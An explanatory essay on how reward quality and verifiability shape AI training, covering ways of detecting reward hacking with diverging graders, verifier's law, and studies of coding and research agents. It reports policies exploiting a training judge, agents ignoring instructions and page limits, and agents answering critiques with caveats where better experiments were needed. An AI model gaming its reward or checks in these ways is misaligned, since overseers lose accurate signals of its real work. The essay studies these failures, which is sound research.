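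With an answer key, a developer can check every response. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* checked all 25,600 responses in each training run. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps, with no sign of reward hacking.

*Rubric Dropout* made the comparison without an answer key. GPT-4o-mini supplied the training reward. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same test responses. In medicine, the score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72 percent. In science, the score from the stronger judge had fallen 22 points from its peak by step 600.

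Two graders' scores moving in opposite directions is better evidence of reward hacking than a large gap between them. A gap alone may only mean that one grader is stricter, but a constant difference in strictness can't make one score fall while the other rises. This comparison could still give a false alarm or miss a real problem if the trusted grader's errors change as the policy changes.

The following invented numbers illustrate an audit of one policy trained jointly on code and health advice. For code, the reward comes from the training tests, and the trusted score comes from hidden tests. For advice, the reward comes from a reward model, and the trusted score is the percentage of replies that physicians consider sound. The last column shows how often the reward model agrees with the physicians about which of two replies is better.

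| Step | Code reward | Hidden tests | Advice reward | Physicians | Advice pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 38 | 50 | 45 | 70% |
| 100 | 52 | 49 | 60 | 52 | 64% |
| 200 | 60 | 57 | 68 | 55 | 55% |
| 300 | 66 | 62 | 75 | 53 | 46% |
| 400 | 70 | 66 | 81 | 48 | 42% |

On code, the reward gained 30 points and the score on hidden tests gained 28. On advice, the reward gained 31 points, but the physicians' score gained only 3. The physicians' score rose until about step 200 and then fell, as one would expect once the reward model ranks fewer than half of the pairs correctly.

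*EvalStop* (2026) uses a simple rule that stops training after several declines in a row and keeps the best version of the model from before the decline. In a simulation, the rule wrongly stopped 1.5 percent of healthy runs. A developer who required two declines would stop at step 400 and go back to step 200.

Going back to step 200 would also undo 9 points of progress on code. The developer could then resume training on code alone, while still checking advice, because training on code can also change the model's advice. DeepSeek similarly used preference rewards for only part of R1's training, but added them at the end, in the last 400 steps.

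The last column also helps the developer choose a repair. This reward model started out fairly accurate and got worse as the policy changed, so routing or fresh comparisons from the current policy would be sensible next. If it had ranked only half of the pairs correctly at step 0, it would have needed better labels or a better specialist. If both advice scores had risen together but slowly, the developer should have looked at the domain's weight in training instead.

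### The shortage of trusted graders

The audit is easy for code, where hidden tests take almost no effort to run, but hard for advice, where the reward is most likely to fail. If physicians grade 200 replies at each check, the difference between two checks has a standard error of about 5 points, so the fall from 55 to 48 could be chance. With 800 replies per check, the standard error is about 2.5 points and the fall is clear. But five checks would require 4,000 judgements, which at ten minutes each would take physicians about 670 hours, not including time spent comparing pairs of replies.

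A stronger model is cheaper than a physician, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 still cost 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini in *Rubric Dropout*. A stronger model is also less trustworthy than a physician because it may share the training judge's weaknesses, even though the three models on the panel in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* agreed with medical and science experts about as well as experts agree with each other.

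Less expensive checks can replace some of the expert review. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends tracking changes in the score distribution, how often graders disagree, and which responses get unusually high rewards with little independent support. A developer could send mainly those responses to experts. The audit would still need some randomly chosen responses, because a developer can't estimate average quality from suspicious cases alone.

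A few expert labels can also help to correct a large amount of unreliable feedback. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, estimate two error rates for each response: the chance that a good response gets a negative rating (μ) and the chance that a bad one gets a positive rating (ν). Then

share of good responses = (share of positive ratings − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

Two kinds of reply can have the same approval rate even if one kind is good less often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users approve of 60 percent of neutral replies and 60 percent of reassuring ones, and that they reject 10 percent of good replies of either kind (μ = 0.1). If they approve of 30 percent of bad neutral replies, half of the neutral replies are good. If they approve of 50 percent of bad reassuring replies, only a quarter of the reassuring replies are good.

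CleanRM estimates the error rates by matching the corrected ratings to a small set of trusted labels on similar responses. Pan and colleagues report that it produces more accurate reward models and better policies than earlier methods for noisy labels. The method assumes that every response has a true label that an expert could supply. This assumption is reasonable when the question is whether a changing mole needs an examination, but much less reasonable when it is whether someone should forgive a sibling.

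## Frontier models: does their uneven ability follow reward quality?

Most controlled experiments on rewards used small models, which researchers can train many times while changing one thing at a time. Outsiders can't do this with frontier models (the strongest ones), and the developers seldom publish such comparisons. The evidence on frontier models therefore comes mostly from observing which tasks they do well and how fast they improve at each. Two prominent AI researchers have argued that models do best where success is easy to check.

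### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei (2025) argues that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Some tasks are much easier to check than to do, such as a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but moments to check. Others are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but testing it takes years. Writing an answer key or a good set of tests in advance can make checking easier.

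Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train on:

- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- A developer can check many solutions at once.
- The result of the check closely follows the quality of the solution.
- The check can rank many solutions to the same problem.

Only the fourth describes reward quality. The second and third concern how much time and effort checking takes, so verifier's law predicts that models will be weak at some tasks even when the reward is accurate. DeepSeek, for example, did little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks because the tests ran too slowly.

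Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar claim in November 2025. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Karpathy calls verifiability the "most predictive feature" to look at, and asks how far an AI can "practice" a task. To practice, the model must be able to start over and make many attempts, and an automated process must be able to reward each one. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel likewise argues that a task must be cheap to repeat.

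The scale of DeepSeek's R1-Zero training shows why the cost of checking each response matters. The model trained for 10,400 steps with 512 responses per step, or about 5.3 million responses. If each check took one second, checking them all would take about 1,500 hours of computing, which a developer could spread over many machines. If each check took ten minutes on a server with eight GPUs, the total would be about 7 million GPU hours, or $14 million at an assumed price of $2 per GPU hour. A leading laboratory could pay this for one valuable skill, but probably not for hundreds.

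As evidence for the law, Wei points out that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. But Wei also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. AI's success on popular benchmarks is therefore weak evidence about tasks that are hard to check, because few of those benchmarks include such tasks.

### OpenAI's coding agents

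Records of everyday work cover a wider range of tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) examines how coding agents are speeding up the company's own research. A coding agent is a language model that can read files, run programs and work through a task in many steps. OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed a task without human intervention, and grouped tasks by how long it estimated a person would need.

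Coding agents' success rates varied widely by task, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs a finished model for its users (inference and serving).

Serving code is among the agents' weakest tasks, which is surprising if models are good at code and bad at everything else. Verifier's law is consistent with this result only under some assumptions about what serving code requires. A program can quickly check that a server returns the right output for a few requests, but testing whether the server stays fast and stable under heavy traffic takes expensive hardware and realistic load. Wei uses a website like Instagram as an example of something easy to check, because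 anyone can quickly see whether it works. But a visitor can see only that the pages load, not whether the site would survive a surge in traffic or keep its users' data safe.

The high score on monitoring is harder to explain. Monitoring is not especially easy to check, because a missed problem may not show up for days. The tasks may be easier, since an agent that reports nothing wrong will usually be right if most training runs are healthy. The gap between 79 and 25 percent therefore mixes the effects of difficulty and verifiability, which can't be separated using these two figures alone.

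Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a contrasting test in which each new Claude model is given code that trains a small AI model. Claude has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a speedup of 4 times.

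Speed also matters in serving code, so the two tasks probably call for some of the same skills. But in Anthropic's test the goal never changes, the score is a measured time, and Claude can retry any number of times. This fits Karpathy's conditions better than it fits a simple division between code and other work. It is still a loose comparison between different models at different companies, and Anthropic's task is smaller and better defined.

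OpenAI's agents also improved between March and October. Their success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The success rate rose by almost as many points on the longer tasks, which counts against the idea that agents aren't improving at long tasks, but the length of a task doesn't measure how easy it is to check.

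OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, which could change the success rate a lot. Suppose agents succeed on 70 percent of the easy tasks in a time band and 20 percent of the hard ones. If one task in ten is easy, their success rate is 25 percent. If half of the tasks are easy, it is 45 percent, although the agents are no better. The success rate could also understate improvement, since researchers tend to give more capable agents harder work.

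Some evidence supports that second pattern. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes an earlier OpenAI analysis that sorted agent activity into six phases of research, from choosing a direction to communicating the findings. Between January and August 2026, researchers gave agents longer and more complex tasks and used them more across the stages of research, but still rarely used them for high-level planning. Verifier's law would predict this, because it is hard to check whether a research direction was good. But researchers may also keep planning for themselves because they enjoy it or are responsible for the result.

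### Code that passes tests but is not ready to use

Within a single piece of work, some qualities are also easier to verify than others. Tests can reward code for running but not for being easy to read. If training on tests shapes what models learn, we would expect their code to pass tests more often than it satisfies a human reviewer.

An early comparison from August 2025 found this pattern. Researchers gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its code passed the project developers' tests 38 percent of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. The researchers reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand and found none that a project could merge (add to its code) without further work. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, but all four included too few tests of their own and three had poor documentation. The researchers estimated that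 a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of these four.

In a larger follow-up in March 2026, four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, without knowing which patches were human. They accepted only 68 percent of the human patches, so some rejections reflect changing standards or personal taste. After adjusting for this, the study still found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

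The patches came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have been trained on its problems or solutions. Contamination inflates scores, but it probably doesn't explain the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments, because a model that had memorized the original human patch would produce code that a maintainer had already accepted.

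It is uncertain whether the gap is growing. The share of patches that maintainers would merge rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the share that passed the tests, but the standard error was 5.5 points. Among models that were the best available at their release, the difference was only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

The gap could also have causes other than poor rewards. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises the patch. A clearer request for documentation or a second attempt might remove many of the faults. If so, the models already had the skill but didn't use it unprompted, which is a smaller problem than lacking it.

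### Do less checkable abilities improve as fast?

Anthropic argues that its models are improving at more than easily measured skills. It says every ability it can measure, including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks, has followed the same curve so far. The philosopher Toby Ord disputed this the same month, arguing that models improve less on tasks that are harder to check and that their scores on those tasks may level off lower.

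Anthropic's main evidence comes from its employees' sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an explainer on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), gives these approximate success rates in percent:

| Task | September 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Under 80 | 90 |
| Routine | 65 | 90 |
| Substantial | Under 40 | Over 80 |
| Open-ended | Under 20 | 76 |

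Success on open-ended tasks rose the most, by at least 56 points. The easier tasks had less room to improve, but the result also holds for the odds of success (successes divided by failures), which allow for this. The odds rose at least twelvefold on open-ended tasks and about fivefold on routine tasks.

These figures contradict Ord less than they seem to, because Anthropic uses "open-ended" for problems without a clear specification, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. People can still check the results of such work. In Anthropic's example, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging flag that triggered the crash, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days. The engineer could not have specified the solution in advance,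 but once Claude had found it, it was easy to check that the jobs no longer crashed.

The table therefore shows that Claude has become much better at vague problems, many of which may have clear tests of success. It gives little evidence about work such as advising someone on a family conflict, where the result is hard to judge.

The scoring method is another weakness. A Claude model judged each session and counted it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. The user's corrections give the judge some evidence that doesn't come from a model. But a user who misses a mistake won't correct it, and a judge from the same family as the agent may miss it too. Anthropic also notes that changes in workload can shift the success rates in the short term.

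For code quality, Anthropic relies mostly on its employees' opinions. Many believe Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is about as good now, though not all agree. This would be stronger evidence if reviewers had compared the code without knowing who wrote it.

Anthropic also tried to measure research judgement. It found 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, picked the better of Claude's suggestion and the researcher's actual decision. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51 percent of these comparisons and Claude Mythos Preview won 64 percent, each with a margin of error of about 8.5 points. The scores suggest that newer models have better judgement than older ones. They don't show that Claude has better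 judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had done badly.

We can't tell from this result whether judgement improves as fast as more checkable skills, because the two aren't measured on a common scale. A speedup can grow from 3 times to 52 times and beyond, while a win rate can't exceed 100 percent. Saying that they follow "the same curve" can therefore mean little more than that both numbers are rising.

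Ord's suggestion about levelling off is even harder to test, because abilities with different limits can look alike for a long time. Suppose that a model's score on a task is

score = K × 2^t / (K + 2^t)

where K is the highest score it will ever reach and t is time, in units of the early doubling period. For a checkable task with a limit of 95 percent and a less checkable one with a limit of 60 percent, the scores in percent would be:

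| Time | Limit of 95 | Limit of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 14 | 13 |
| 6 | 38 | 31 |
| 8 | 69 | 49 |
| 10 | 87 | 57 |

Normal variation would hide the difference up to time 4, and only after that would it be clear that one task is levelling off. If the judge is right, Claude's 76 percent on open-ended sessions rules out a low limit for that mixture of tasks. Research taste and personal advice could still have a low limit, because Anthropic has no comparable series for them.

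Anthropic acknowledges large gaps in Claude's ability to choose goals, and says it is unclear whether current training methods could close them. It thinks progress is unlikely to stall, partly because Claude has improved at other skills that once seemed out of reach, such as explaining jokes.

### Research without a fixed target

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take a position closer to Ord's. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

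Their evidence includes an experiment that Kapoor and Narayanan helped run. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. It had to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would conference submissions.

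The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed ideas much like those of the original authors, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested again on one of the questions with OpenAI's own agent software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

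Agents got a very different result in an Anthropic project on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's full ability each approach recovered. Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent in a week. The agents recovered 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and how to score it.

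The contrast between the two projects is what verifier's law predicts, though they differ in more than the scoring. Agents with a score to raise could try one idea after another and keep what worked, while agents without one had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. The scored agents' success also depended on the particular score they were given, since their method did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's production-scale models.

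Some failures that Kirgis and colleagues found don't fit the law. The agents exceeded strict page limits, ignored instructions about how long to explore, and used less than half of their model-use budget. A short program could check all of these. Models may do badly here because their training seldom includes projects that last for days, rather than because nobody can tell whether they succeeded.

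The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times. The reviewers never accepted a draft, and they raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of running better experiments. An LLM judge might therefore already be good enough to provide a reward for research papers, at least until the policy learned to exploit it.

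Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers, who had already answered the questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written them. The experiment supports the claim that there is a chasm, but it took place at one point in time, and showing that the chasm is growing would require repeated measurements. Kirgis and colleagues plan to run the test on more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, which would begin to provide those measurements.

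### Other explanations for the same pattern

Even if models were clearly better at tasks whose answers can be checked, that would not prove that rewards caused the difference, because checkable tasks differ from other tasks in several ways.

Domains differ in how much data models learn from before any reinforcement learning. The web contains a vast amount of code, often with tests, bug reports and discussions of what went wrong, but few full records of a doctor's reasoning or a family's attempt at reconciliation. The Riverside team's base model, for instance, could already solve more than half of the HumanEval problems. Pretraining could also explain the poor results on serving code. A company's serving systems are usually private and built around its own hardware, so a model may have seen little code like them. Resource-intensive checking would produce the same weakness, and OpenAI's success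 rates alone aren't enough to tell which matters more.

Models' uneven ability may also reflect what companies choose to work on. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) notes that OpenAI originally designed its Codex agent for software development. Programmers were early customers, and the developers of the models could use the tool themselves. The number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. If commercial priorities explain much of the unevenness, models should now improve faster at the work these new users bring. But progress on the hardest-to-check parts of that work should remain slow despite the demand if verifiability is the main limit.

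A company's priorities and its rewards are hard to separate in practice. A company has more reason to invest where it can measure progress, and paying customers give it a reason to build a reward where none exists. After OpenAI began to work on health advice, for example, its targeted reward for good judgement improved that advice. Skills also transfer, as the Riverside runs showed for maths, so a model may do well on tasks that nobody has rewarded directly.

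The apparent pattern may also depend partly on what people can measure. If a model improved equally at giving advice and at mathematics, the improvement in mathematics would be easier to see, because anyone can compare answers with a key. This would make the gap look larger than it is. The patches that passed tests but failed human review suggest an error in the other direction, since the tests made the models look more useful than they were. Both errors can occur at once, so better measurement might widen or narrow the gap.

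Even checkable abilities are becoming harder to measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reports this for skills relevant to AI research. METR, which tests frontier models, had already found that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what its existing tasks could measure. Once a model solves nearly everything in a test, its score stops rising even if its ability keeps improving. Open-ended abilities could then appear to catch up because scores on checkable tasks have levelled off.

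An experiment on serving code could separate some of these explanations. A developer could build a fast, realistic load test and train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with the load test as its reward and the other with the existing reward. Pretraining and commercial priorities would be the same for both. Engineers who didn't know which copy had written the code would then judge whether it was fit to use. If the first copy did much better, poor or expensive checking had been limiting the model. If the two did equally well, the developer should next examine the model's knowledge of serving systems.
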